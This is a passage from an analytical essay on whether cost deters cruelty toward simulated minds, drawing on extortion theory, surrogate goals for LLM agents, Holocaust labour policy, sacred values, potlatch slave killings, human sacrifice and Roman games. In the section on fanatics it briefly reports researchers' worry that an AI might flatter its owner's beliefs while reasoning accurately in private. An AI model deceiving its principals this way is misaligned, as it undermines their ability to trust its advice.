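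MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the same concern that makes moral trade possible also makes people vulnerable to extortion. In their example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

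Extortion differs from moral trade in what would happen if nobody could pay. The shipowner would torment the copy anyway, so the daughter is better off being able to pay him to stop. Alice would leave the animals alone, because her only reason to threaten them is Bob's concern. A fund that paid people to abstain could therefore restrain sadists but also attract extortionists who have no interest in suffering.

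Threats that were carried out could destroy most of the value of the future even if they used only a small fraction of the world's resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to two reasons, either of which could be enough: many moral views give bad outcomes more weight than good ones, and suffering may take fewer resources to produce than enough happiness to make up for it. Even if nobody ever carried out a threat, people with good values might lose most of their resources to extortion, since they may be less willing to make threats themselves.

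It is unclear how likely any of this is. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that they haven't studied the problem in depth and that little has been written about it publicly, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. They still think it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifice.

### Refusing, forbidding and redirecting threats

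If everyone knows that a person never gives in, s is zero and an extortionist can only lose money by threatening them. Opportunity cost then protects the potential victims again, at least from extortionists who want money. According to *Roko's Basilisk*, Yudkowsky argues that rational agents should strongly oppose anyone who bargains by threatening to do the opposite of what the other side values, because they wouldn't want to live in a world where such tactics are common.

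But refusal can fail to prevent the harm. Schelling thought that real obstinacy could deter a threat if the other side noticed it before committing to carry the threat out. If they notice only afterwards, both sides lose. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first, and if both commit at once, the threat is carried out. It is also hard to convince an extortionist that you will never give in when you obviously care a great deal about the victims.

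The law could help, although Krauss doubts that American extortion law covers cases like Toby's. Extortion law protects people from threats to their own property, and the rabbit belonged to the man making the threat. The legal scholar Stephen Sachs has proposed a new offence, "extortionate destruction", to fill this gap. The way courts treat spite fences offers a precedent. People can generally build an ugly fence on their own land, but it can be illegal if they build it only to annoy a neighbour or to get paid for taking it down. A similar rule could forbid the owner of a simulated mind from demanding money to spare it. A ban on the torment itself would also apply to sadists.

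Researchers have also looked for ways to make executed threats harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes giving an AI agent the additional goal of preventing some harmless event. The agent cares about this event as much as about the real harm and responds to threats of either in the same way. An extortionist can then threaten to cause the harmless event and have as much bargaining power as before. If the agent refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, nobody gets hurt. This works only if the extortionist believes the agent has the additional goal. He also needs some reason to prefer the harmless threat, such as a lower cost or a lighter penalty.

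Surrogate goals belong to a wider class of arrangements called safe Pareto improvements. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) considers players who can make binding agreements before a game begins. They agree to play a substitute game with the same structure, in which every outcome is better for all of them than the matching outcome in the original. Even a breakdown in bargaining does less damage, and the players don't have to agree on how likely a breakdown is. An extortionist who only wants money has no reason to object to this, but a sadist might, because he would no longer get the suffering he wanted if the other side refused his demand.

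## Ideology that disregards cost

The shipowner would spare his victim if somebody paid him enough, and most extortionists would rather collect a ransom than make anyone suffer. But some people consider cruelty a duty and may keep it up whatever they lose by it. A war for survival tests this severely, because a losing state has few resources to spare for cruelty that doesn't help it win.

Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews during World War II, while it was short of workers. The comparison with suffering simulations is loose, since the Nazis mainly wanted to kill Jews, not keep them alive in pain. But the Holocaust is the best-documented case of a government acting on hatred under extreme economic pressure.

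### The letter on economic considerations

In the autumn of 1941, Hinrich Lohse governed Ostland, the Nazi name for the occupied Baltic states and part of Belarus. German killing squads were shooting huge numbers of Jews there, including craftsmen the army needed. On 15 November Lohse asked Berlin whether he was supposed to have all the Jews killed regardless of age, sex and economic requirements. He called getting rid of them a most important task but thought it had to be compatible with war production, according to the translation in *Nazi Letters on Execution of Jews*.

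Otto Bräutigam, an official at the Reich Ministry for the Occupied Eastern Territories, replied on 18 December. He wrote that, in principle, "economic considerations are not to be taken into account" and that Lohse should settle any further questions with the regional head of the SS and police. The letter, which Nuremberg prosecutors numbered 3666-PS, appears in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The “Final Solution”*.

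In practice, the need for labor still mattered. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Lohse Orders Halt to Killing of Jewish Skilled Workers* gives an order from early December, before the reply from Berlin, in which Lohse demanded an end to the killing of Jewish workers who couldn't be replaced. The army's chief quartermaster had complained that arms plants and repair workshops were losing them. In Lithuania, the killing squad's commander, Karl Jäger, reported on 1 December that he had wanted to shoot the remaining Jewish workers and their families, but that the army and the civil administration had forbidden it. About 34,500 people were still alive, and many of them lived until 1943 or later.

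An employee of the armaments inspectorate in Ukraine bypassed official channels to send a secret letter to General Georg Thomas, the army's armaments chief. He estimated that the Germans had already shot 150,000 to 200,000 Jews in the region with no regard for the economy. He asked who was supposed to produce anything if they also let the prisoners of war die and the cities starve. Prosecutors presented the letter at Nuremberg in December 1945, according to the transcript on the history website PHDN.

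### Killing workers during a labour shortage

In September 1942 General Curt von Gienanth, the army's commander in central Poland, warned that Jews made up 300,000 of the region's million or so industrial workers, and that about 100,000 of them were skilled. He accepted the murder of Jews but wanted it to proceed without harming war production. He lost his post within weeks. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, answered that the SS would gather the genuine armaments workers in a few camps, and that these Jews too would disappear one day, as Hitler wished.

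On 3 and 4 November 1943, the SS and police shot about 42,000 Jewish forced labourers in the Lublin district, even though Germany was so short of labour that it was bringing in millions of foreign workers. Himmler may have acted partly out of fear, because prisoners had recently revolted at two death camps.

The labour shortage delayed many murders and prevented some, but it didn't make the Nazis give up their aim. About two million Soviet prisoners of war had died in German captivity by February 1942, many of them from hunger, before the Germans began trying to keep more of them alive to work. When the Germans deported more than 430,000 Jews from Hungary in 1944, they selected roughly a quarter for forced labour and murdered most of the others on arrival.

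Stalin also did himself serious damage by purging his army. Between 1937 and early 1939 his secret police killed three of the Soviet Union's five marshals and arrested thousands of other officers, although a European war was becoming likely. After the Red Army fought badly against Finland, he released some of the survivors, including Konstantin Rokossovsky, who became one of his best commanders. Stalin may have been afraid of a coup, so the purge wasn't necessarily cruelty for its own sake. But he changed course only after much of the damage was done.

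### How few trains the deportations took

*Deutsche Reichsbahn and Deportation* (Kill, 2023) reports the railway historian Alfred Mierzejewski's finding that the deportations posed no challenge compared with the total number of trains that ran during the war. According to David Cesarani, a biographer of the SS organiser Adolf Eichmann, 30,000 trains ran on a typical day in 1941–42, and two of them carried deportees. Both accounts weigh against the common argument that the railways prove the Nazis put genocide ahead of winning the war.

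Deportation trains travelled slowly and often a long way, so they kept their wagons in use for longer than most trains did. But even if each was away for ten days, only about 20 would have been in use at once. BuzzFeed News' *The Nazis Killed 25% Of The Holocaust's Victims In Just Three Months* reports that the mathematician Lewi Stone studied the deadliest phase of the Holocaust using railway records of 480 deportations from 393 Polish towns and ghettos. By Cesarani's figure, the German railways ran 480 trains about every 23 minutes.

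The deportations brought the railways little money either. Kill notes that "special trains for individual orderers" made up 0.04% of the railways' 1942 accounts, or nearly 3.8 million Reichsmarks. The figure is only a rough guide to the cost, because few invoices survive and the SS could send trains on credit.

The SS also forced the Reich Association of Jews in Germany to open a special account for "donations" from people about to be deported, then used the money to cover their transport and enrich the state. This pushes p in the spending condition towards zero for the persecutor, however much the train costs to run.

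Officials also dealt with the shortage of trains in ways that made the deportees' journeys worse. *Deutsche Reichsbahn*, published by EHRI, a European network of Holocaust archives, says that each train initially carried 2,000 people but that some carried as many as 5,000 once the war had turned against Germany. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Railways and the Holocaust* says that deportees sometimes waited for days on side tracks, without food or water, while other trains passed. The shortage also slowed the murders. From mid-December 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, the railways suspended deportations in occupied Poland for about a month. On 20 January 1943 Himmler wrote to the transport ministry asking for more trains.

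Some historians think the deportations did more harm to the German war effort. In an article for HistoryNet, Robert Citino (2012) argues that they took trains the army could have used in four crises: the attack on Moscow, the Stalingrad campaign, the battle of Kursk and the Allied landings in Normandy. He accepts that it will never be easy to prove that the deportations made Germany lose a battle. The Hungarian deportations, which overlapped with the fighting in Normandy, took about 147 trains over eight weeks, or fewer than three a day. Peter Hayes, in an essay for *German Railroads, Jewish Souls* (Browning, Hayes and Hilberg, 2019), rejects the common belief that the Nazis gave the annihilation of the Jews priority over the war.

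The murder of workers is therefore better evidence than the trains that the Nazis would sacrifice a great deal for their hatred. The deportations took nearly three million people to their deaths using perhaps one train in 15,000, which shows how few resources mass murder can require. If an actor spent the same share of its income on cruelty, and its resources otherwise grew at 30% a year, it would take about 35,000 years to fall to half the size of a rival that spent nothing on it.

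### Food, plunder and economic planning

Some historians think the Nazis had economic reasons for much of the killing. In *Architects of Annihilation* (1991), Götz Aly and Susanne Heim described German planners who considered eastern Europe overpopulated. The planners saw removing the Jews, many of whom were small traders and craftsmen, as a way to modernise the region's economy. In *Hitler's Beneficiaries* (2005), Aly argued that the regime used stolen property to help pay for the war and keep ordinary Germans loyal.

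Christian Gerlach puts more weight on food. Germany cut its citizens' rations in the spring of 1942, and officials wanted more grain from occupied Poland. Gerlach argues that this led them to speed up the murder of Jews, especially those who weren't working for the Germans. If so, scarcity protected skilled workers for a while but hastened the deaths of their parents and children.

On this view, some of the killing was a means to other ends, and the officials responsible paid close attention to cost. That makes the Holocaust weaker evidence that ideology overrides economics, but it doesn't suggest that economic pressure is a safeguard.

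Other historians, including Ulrich Herbert, reply that ideology took priority. Economic goals don't explain why the Nazis singled out Jews, or why they pursued them where there was little to gain. In the summer of 1944, with Germany retreating on every front, they sent about 1,800 Jews from the islands of Rhodes and Kos by ship to mainland Greece, then by rail to Auschwitz. Gerlach doesn't deny that racism mattered. Most plausibly, ideology determined who the victims were, while food, labour and transport affected how soon they died.

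### Sacred values and offers of money

Psychologists call a value sacred when people refuse to trade it for money or other ordinary goods. Most parents would be outraged if a stranger offered to buy their child, and a higher offer wouldn't change that. Someone who regards the punishment of unbelievers as sacred might react the same way to an offer of payment.

Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues tested such reactions in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007). They questioned 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required a painful compromise, such as giving up land or the refugees' right to return to their former homes. Some participants considered the compromise alone, while others considered it with an added material benefit, such as money, or with a symbolic concession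 in which the other side gave up something it held sacred.

Among participants who regarded the issue as sacred, the material benefit increased anger and support for violence, even though it made the deal economically better. The symbolic concession reduced both. Just under half of the settlers believed that Jews must never give up any of the land, whatever the benefit, and the rest were more receptive to money. The experiment shows that a payment can backfire, but it doesn't show how often one would, because nobody had to accept a real deal or act on their anger.

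This is a problem for paying people not to run suffering simulations, because the condition for running one despite an offer, v/λ > p + b, assumes that the payment b doesn't affect v. Suppose a zealot would pay $20 to make a heretic's copy suffer for an hour, and the processor costs $3.50. An offer of $18 would stop the shipowner. But if the offer insults the zealot so much that the hour becomes worth $60 to him, he will run the simulation, and a larger offer might make him angrier still. A public apology from the heretic's family might work better than a payment.

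But even sacred values are less rigid than people say. In *Thinking the Unthinkable* (2003), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reviewed evidence that people express outrage at trading a sacred value for money but often accept the same trade when someone describes it as, for example, a tragic choice between two sacred values. The Nazi officials who spared workers could likewise say they were putting victory ahead of profit.

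Sacred values can also protect potential victims, because a person who regards torture as unthinkable won't run a suffering simulation for any amount of money.

### Atrocities since 1800

The researchers who ran the survey about creating hell also examined how much harm fanatical ideologies have done. They define fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, hatred of enemies seen as evil, and readiness to use any means against them, including violence. They counted 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. These episodes killed 266 million people in total, 181 million of them in the ten worst.

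The researchers considered fanaticism a major cause of eight of the ten. The exceptions were the First World War, which they put down mainly to competition between the great powers, and King Leopold II's rule in the Congo, where the main motive was greed. They also classified the motives behind every episode that killed more than 500,000 people. They attributed 174 million of the 253 million deaths in these episodes (69%) to fanatical actors and 40 million (16%) to non-fanatical ones.

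The researchers acknowledge that these figures depend on many judgement calls. They counted only intentional killing, so they included the famine that Stalin deliberately made worse in Ukraine but left out the roughly 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward. They divided the Second World War into three entries. They included deaths from hunger and disease for three older episodes because the records are poor. They also started in 1800, which excludes most of the Atlantic slave trade, which killed more than 15 million people for profit.

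One reader objected that the Mongols had conquered and slaughtered without much ideology, and that beliefs often just accompany wars that would have happened anyway. The researchers replied that ideology was never the only cause, but that some atrocities, such as the Holocaust and Stalin's purge, plausibly wouldn't have happened without it.

The count doesn't record what the killers gave up, so it can't show that they ignored those losses. Some may have spent little on the killing or even profited from it. The count also includes only atrocities, so it doesn't show how many fanatical movements never killed anyone. But it does suggest that people with extreme hatreds have gained control of powerful states often enough to account for much of the worst violence of the past two centuries.

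### Why fanatics tend to lose

Competition could still protect future victims if it kept fanatics from gaining much power. The researchers think fanatics are more likely to lose in the long run than to take over the world. Fanatics start from a weak position, since liberal democracies produce about 75% of the world's output. The researchers counted only three authoritarian states clearly under fanatical rule: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together these had about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its output.

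Dogma also leads to damaging mistakes. The Nazis dismissed relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", which contributed to the failure of their nuclear programme. They also drove out scientists who then worked for their enemies. The Islamic State wasted resources defending Dabiq, a Syrian town of little strategic value, because a prophecy named it as the site of a final battle. Fanatics also find it hard to keep allies. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for less than two years before Hitler invaded the Soviet Union.

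Fanatical governments can reduce these losses by letting their engineers think freely about weapons while enforcing dogma everywhere else. The Nazis built the V-2 rocket, and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons partly with stolen secrets. Advanced AI might make this compromise harder, because a system forced to agree with its owner's ideology could give worse advice than one trained to find the truth. But the researchers warn that an AI might learn to flatter its owner's beliefs while reasoning accurately in private.

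Fanatics have some advantages too. They may use methods that others reject and risk their lives to seize power, and their threats are easier to believe. Some plan over decades. Religious fundamentalists tend to have more children than secular people, so they could slowly gain ground, as the fanatics do in Crawford's model.

Even when a fanatical state loses, it may lose too late to help its victims. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years and killed about two-thirds of Europe's Jews before foreign armies destroyed it.

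### How fanatics could keep a share of power

Fanatics might also survive without ever winning. The researchers worry about a future in which fanatics permanently control a small part of the universe, perhaps 1%, while more tolerant societies control the rest. Even that 1% could contain an astronomical amount of suffering.

North Korea shows how a weak state can survive. Its economy produces only about $30 billion a year, but it probably spends around a quarter of that on its military and nuclear weapons, which make invading it extremely dangerous. If defence becomes easier relative to attack, especially across the distances of space, other weak regimes might be just as secure.

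Their own people might not be able to remove them either. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, and the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia fell only after foreign invasions. AI could help such governments watch everyone, and it could replace soldiers who might refuse orders. A ruler who could live for centuries, or run as a computer program, might never have to hand over power. These scenarios are speculative, and the researchers also take seriously the possibility that one power will gain control of everything.

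Stronger countries may be able to intervene but decide it isn't worth it. They may also need a fanatical government's help against somebody else, as the United States and Britain needed Stalin's against Hitler.

A regime with 0.5% of today's world output would have about $550 billion a year. If it spent 1% of that on torment, it could rent enough processors to run about 180,000 brain-sized minds at the middle estimate. If it already owned the processors and paid only for electricity, it could run about 11 million for the same money. Other governments have known about North Korea's prison camps for decades without going to war to close them, and they might be even less willing to fight for victims who existed only on a computer.

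## Wealth and cruelty as display

Fanatics may be cruel whatever it costs them, but wealth can make much weaker motives dangerous. Rich people miss the money less, so a passing whim may be enough. They may also want to show off, and then the expense becomes part of the attraction.

### How wealth makes whims affordable

Suppose again that the satisfaction people get from spending grows with its logarithm. In symbols, U = k ln x, where x is annual spending and k is a constant. One more dollar then adds λ = k/x, and the most an actor would pay for a first hour of cruelty is

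v/λ = vx/k

This limit rises in proportion to spending. The shipowner's λ was 1 when he spent $1 million a year, so k is one million. The table compares his grudge, worth 20 units for the first hour, with an idle curiosity worth a thousandth of a unit.

| Annual spending | λ | Most the curious person would pay | Most the person with a grudge would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 20 | practically nothing | $1 |
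| $1 million | 1 | a tenth of a cent | $20 |
| $1 billion | 0.001 | $1 | $20,000 |
| $1 trillion | 0.000001 | $1,000 | $20 million |

If an hour of simulated torment costs $3.50 on a rented processor, the price deters the curious person until their total spending reaches $3.5 billion a year. That threshold falls to $60 million if they use their own idle machine, where the hour costs six cents in electricity.

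Nobody in the table becomes any crueller. The grudge is always worth one fifty-thousandth of its owner's annual spending.

Wealth also makes mild kindness affordable. Someone who spends $1 million a year and would give a tenth of a cent to prevent an hour of suffering would give $1,000 if they spent $1 trillion a year. If mild kindness is more common than mild cruelty, growing wealth could protect more victims than it endangers, provided kind people know about the victims and can help them.

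The formula works less well for people who mainly want to outrank each other. If two tycoons both want the largest yacht in the harbour and both their fortunes double, they will build bigger yachts and neither will be closer to winning. Such people always have a use for more money, so they have less to spare for whims, but they might take up cruelty if it raised their standing.

### When the expense is the attraction

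In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen called spending of this kind conspicuous consumption. People buy expensive and often useless things to show that they can afford them. A cheaper version wouldn't serve the purpose, so demand for some luxuries may rise with their price.

Later researchers developed the idea into the theory of costly signalling. A signal of some quality is convincing if only people who have that quality can bear the burden of sending it. The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued in 1975 that a peacock's tail works this way, because only a healthy bird can cope with such a handicap.

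Suppose a merchant spends $1 million a year and a tycoon spends $100 million, so that λ is 1 for the merchant and 0.01 for the tycoon. Being taken for a tycoon is worth 1,000 units to either of them. The merchant would pay up to $1,000 for a display that achieved this, and the tycoon up to $100,000. If the display costs $50, the merchant could buy it too, so it wouldn't distinguish the tycoon and he has no reason to buy it. He does have a reason at $5,000, because the merchant would no longer pay for it.

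If s is the value of impressing the audience, the spending condition becomes

(v + s)/p > λ

Here s depends on p, and v can be negative. A tycoon who disliked the torment enough to put v at −200 would still gain 800 units from the display and give up only 50 for it. The opportunity cost of compute, which is supposed to prevent cruelty, would make this display impressive, especially during a shortage.

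A low price wouldn't necessarily protect victims either. At the middle estimate, a ruler who wanted to impress people by spending $31 million a year on torment could rent enough processors for 1,000 brain-sized minds. If the price fell by 90%, the ruler would have to torment 10,000 minds to spend the same amount.

People who only want to look rich can do so without cruelty, for example by burning banknotes. To work as a display, cruelty has to convey something more than wealth, such as power over other people's lives or freedom from punishment, and the audience has to admire it.

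### Killing slaves at potlatches

The Indigenous peoples of the Pacific coast from Alaska to Washington held potlatches, ceremonial feasts at which nobles confirmed their titles by giving away or destroying wealth. That wealth included slaves, who made up 10% to 35% of the population by most estimates, according to Sealaska Heritage Institute's *SHI's book about Alaskan Slavery*.

In his 1997 book *Aboriginal Slavery on the Northwest Coast of North America*, reviewed by Archer under the same title, the anthropologist Leland Donald wrote that owners could kill slaves for any reason, and did so at funerals, before whale hunts and to celebrate new houses. KnowBC's *Slavery* describes such killing as usually an act of wealth destruction, which fits Veblen's theory well. *Many seasons ago* (Wengrow and Graeber, 2018) presents slave sacrifice and the burning of heirlooms as part of the nobles'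 fierce rivalry for titles.

Other evidence fits the theory less well. In *Tlingit*, an account from 1887, Niblack reports that masters chose slaves to die at their funerals so that the slaves' spirits could serve them in the next world. A master who held this religious belief would have had a reason for the killing even without an audience. Niblack also says the chosen slaves considered it a great honour, though slaves had little freedom to say otherwise. The Russian missionary Ivan Veniaminov wrote in 1840 that owners generally picked slaves who were sick or weak, which would have worked against the purpose if the point was to give up something valuable.

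Nobles also had more expensive ways to display wealth. *Indigenous Slavery on the Northwest Pacific Coast* (Berg, 2019) summarises prices collected by Donald, which show that a slave exchanged for 15 to 25 beaver skins in the 1820s. In 1840 a "copper", a decorated metal plate that nobles prized, exchanged for eight to ten slaves on average. Breaking one copper therefore destroyed as much wealth as killing eight or more people. Tlingit hosts sometimes freed slaves at a potlatch instead of killing them, which cost the owner just as much.

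The historical record is also poor. Archer complains that Donald relied on figures he rated "low confidence" and repeated fur traders' stories of cannibalism that most historians now reject. One of those traders was known to some contemporaries as "Liar Meares". Archer doesn't dispute that slavery existed, but such sources can't show how often owners killed slaves, or whether they killed more as they grew richer.

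Wengrow and Graeber's comparison with northern California is more informative. The Yurok and their neighbours used shell money, owned private fishing and gathering grounds and admired rich men. Yet they kept few slaves, nearly all of them debtors, and did not sacrifice them. A successful man showed his worth through hard work and self-denial. He ate little, rose before dawn and gathered his own firewood for the sweathouse, although carrying wood was slaves' work further north. Ceremonial clowns made fun of greed and boasting.

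Wengrow and Graeber think the Californians deliberately rejected their northern neighbours' values. Part of their evidence is a story about conquerors who grew fat and lazy on the work of captives and then lost the captives. The anthropologist Robert Bettinger attributes the difference to how each group stored food. Northerners lived on dried salmon, which took a lot of labour to prepare and was worth stealing, so they gained from raiding and slavery. Californians relied more on acorns, which they stored unprocessed. On either account, people can compete hard for wealth without killing anyone to display it.

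### Human sacrifice and social rank

Joseph Watts and colleagues (2016), in *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies*, tested whether sacrifice helped elites keep power. They studied 93 traditional cultures that spoke Austronesian languages, from Madagascar to Easter Island. Most of the people who ordered sacrifices were chiefs or priests, and most victims were slaves or others of low status. Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History's *The Dark Side of Religion* gives the rates:

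| Inherited differences in wealth and status | Cultures with human sacrifice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Moderate | 17 of 46 | 37% |
| High | 18 of 27 | 67% |

These figures alone can't show whether sacrifice or social hierarchy came first. Watts and colleagues therefore used a family tree of the cultures' languages to estimate how the cultures had descended from one another, then worked out how often each trait had appeared and disappeared along the branches. Cultures with sacrifice were less likely to lose their social hierarchy and more likely to develop a rigid class system.

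If this is right, the people who ordered a sacrifice gave up a slave and got a frightened, obedient population in return. The suffering would then have been instrumental, and the economic argument's premise that cruelty brings no benefit would have been false for them. The study doesn't show that wealth makes societies crueller, because it measured inequality of rank, not how rich each culture was. A third of the most unequal cultures had no human sacrifice.

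Scientific American's *How Human Sacrifice Propped Up the Social Order* adds that communities often treated their victims with reverence and affection before killing them, which suggests that they killed out of belief more than sadism. It also quotes the anthropologist Michael Winkelman, who suspects that the study measured socially approved killing in general. Some of the deaths, for instance, were punishments for breaking taboos.

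Other critics question the method because neighbouring peoples copy each other's customs all the time, whereas biologists can usually assume that separate species don't exchange traits. Gray and Watts (*Cultural macroevolution matters*, 2017) reply that simulated language trees stay accurate under realistic amounts of borrowing. This is good evidence for the trees, but weaker evidence that sacrifice passed down the same branches as words for "hand" and "eye". Gray and Watts also stress that sacrifice needn't have benefited the whole group and might not have the same effect in modern societies.

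The strongest disagreement concerns larger societies. Zenpundit's *Turchin on Human Sacrifice and Society* quotes Peter Turchin, a founder of the historical database Seshat, who accepts that sacrifice may have helped god-kings control their subjects. But he thinks such extreme inequality destroyed cooperation and left early states open to rebellion and conquest. An article by the journalist Laura Spinney, reposted by everymintnews (2018), reports the Seshat team's view that sacrifice became harmful to societies of more than about 100,000 people, because people in a large population could more easily disobey or run away. The team had not yet published these results.

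Turchin's account partly supports the idea that competition removes cruelty, though only over many generations and at the level of whole societies. There were long exceptions, such as the Inca, who ruled millions of people and still sacrificed children. In *Did human sacrifice drive complex societies*, Spinney (2018) describes how their descendants continued the practice for decades after the Spanish conquest.

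### Roman games and the price of gladiators

Gladiator fights began as a duty to the dead. Pastor Muñoz (2017), in *Las reformas de Augusto en los munera gladiatoria*, explains that relatives staged a fight in the belief that the loser's blood would help the dead person's spirit. Over time the connection with funerals faded. In 65 BCE Julius Caesar, who was building a political career, presented 320 pairs of gladiators in honour of his father, who had been dead for twenty years. BCcampus' *Costs of Munera and Other Spectacles* notes that politicians spent enormous sums on shows and that some went bankrupt. Those who succeeded could win offices and commands that more than repaid the expense.

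Killing gladiators was expensive. The second-century jurist Gaius discussed a contract under which the organiser paid 20 denarii for each gladiator who came out unhurt and 1,000 for each who died or was maimed. A bloody show therefore proved that its sponsor was rich enough to pay for the deaths. In 249 CE a sponsor in the Italian town of Minturnae boasted in an inscription that eleven leading gladiators had been killed at his show, and that ten bears had been killed "cruelly".

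Marcus Aurelius and his son Commodus proposed price limits to contain the cost of gladiatorial games and curb abuses by the dealers who supplied the fighters. Beggio's *SC de sumptibus gladiatorum* (2025) dates the Senate's response to 177 CE or early 178. A surviving bronze copy of the response, described in Conjunto Arqueológico de Itálica's *Lex Gladiatoria*, records that the emperors also abolished taxes on the shows. According to the history website Imperium Romanum, the rules divided games into price bands, from 30,000–60,000 sesterces up to 150,000–200,000. An ordinary legionary earned 1,200 sesterces a year, so a 30,000-sesterce show cost 25 years of his pay.

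Expense does not seem to have been the whole attraction of giving games. One senator told his colleagues about a man who had planned to appeal against his appointment as a priest because the games he would have to give would ruin him. When the man heard that the reform would make games cheaper, he dropped the appeal and looked forward to the job.

His relief is still compatible with signalling, because the limits applied to his rivals too and everyone could spend less without losing rank. But it does show that many sponsors weren't eager to pay for cruelty. Their office obliged them to provide games, and the crowd expected blood. The emperors wanted to protect the sponsors' fortunes rather than the gladiators, and by making the games cheaper they may have helped the games continue.

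### Rich societies that gave up public cruelty

Wealth by itself does not seem to make people buy more cruelty. Modern states are far richer than ancient ones, and a public hanging would cost them almost nothing, but Britain held its last in 1868 and the United States in 1936. France held its last public guillotining in 1939. Most European states had abolished judicial torture by the early nineteenth century, well before they became rich by today's standards.

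Growing sympathy only partly explains why governments gave up torture and public executions. In *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977), the legal historian John Langbein argued that courts abandoned torture largely because new rules of evidence let them convict people without a confession. Public executions also embarrassed the authorities, because crowds often treated them as a holiday. Governments didn't end them for lack of spectators, since about 20,000 people came to the last one in the United States, in Owensboro, Kentucky. Britain went on hanging people inside prisons until 1964, almost a century after it ended public hangings, which suggests that its support for retribution outlasted its taste for display.

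Nor do all rich countries fit the pattern. Saudi Arabia was still beheading people in public in the 2010s.

Whether public cruelty brings status or disgrace depends on the audience. In 1916 a mob in Waco, Texas, lynched Jesse Washington, a Black teenager, torturing and burning him in front of at least 10,000 people. A local photographer took pictures, and people who saw the murder as something to boast about bought them as postcards. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People then published the same photographs to campaign against lynching, and elsewhere the murder disgraced the town.

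In the formula, s is positive if the audience admires the display and strongly negative if the audience is horrified by it. A company that tormented simulated people to look powerful would probably lose customers and staff. The same display might work for a warlord whose followers admire ruthlessness or a ruler who wants his subjects to fear him.

### Whether a private simulation could impress anyone

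The owner of a home computer can't gain status from a simulation run on it secretly, because nobody else knows about it. An owner who believes that God is watching might still run it, but the motive would be religious, like that of the mourners at a Tlingit funeral who believed that the dead needed servants.

To impress other people, the owner would have to show them the simulation or some evidence of it. They would need to check different things depending on what the owner wants to prove.

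| What the owner wants to prove | What observers need to know | Would a harmless substitute work? |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | That the owner used a lot of computing power | Yes, any expensive computation |
| Ruthlessness | That the owner believed the victim could suffer | Only if it fooled the owner too |
| Power over a particular enemy | That the victim is a copy of that person | Only if it fooled the audience |
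| Loyalty to a criminal group | That exposure would ruin the owner | Only if it would also convince the police |

Wealth is the easiest trait to prove through display, and proving it requires no victim. Bitcoin's computers compete to solve puzzles that take a huge number of guesses, but anyone can check a solution almost instantly. A tycoon could waste a fortune solving such puzzles and publish the answers. A simulated mind in torment would be worse evidence of wealth, because observers would have to trust the owner's claim about how much computing it needed.

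Proving that the victim suffers is much harder. Cryptographers can prove that a computer ran a particular program correctly, although producing the proof usually takes far more computation than running the program. Even a perfect proof would show only which program ran, not whether that program has feelings.

Fakes should therefore be common, as in the market for cruel entertainment. But an owner can look ruthless without settling whether machines are conscious, as long as everyone present believes the victim feels pain and the owner plainly believes it too. If they are right, the victim suffers, even though nobody could have proved it.

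In *Codes of the Underworld* (2009), the sociologist Diego Gambetta describes how criminals prove their reliability by giving each other evidence that could send them to prison. An illegal suffering simulation could serve as this kind of pledge. The owner would give the records to the group, which could report the owner if betrayed. The pledge could be convincing even if the compute cost only a few dollars, because the risk of punishment makes it credible. A heavier penalty would deter most people, but it would also make the crime a better test of loyalty for those still willing to commit it.
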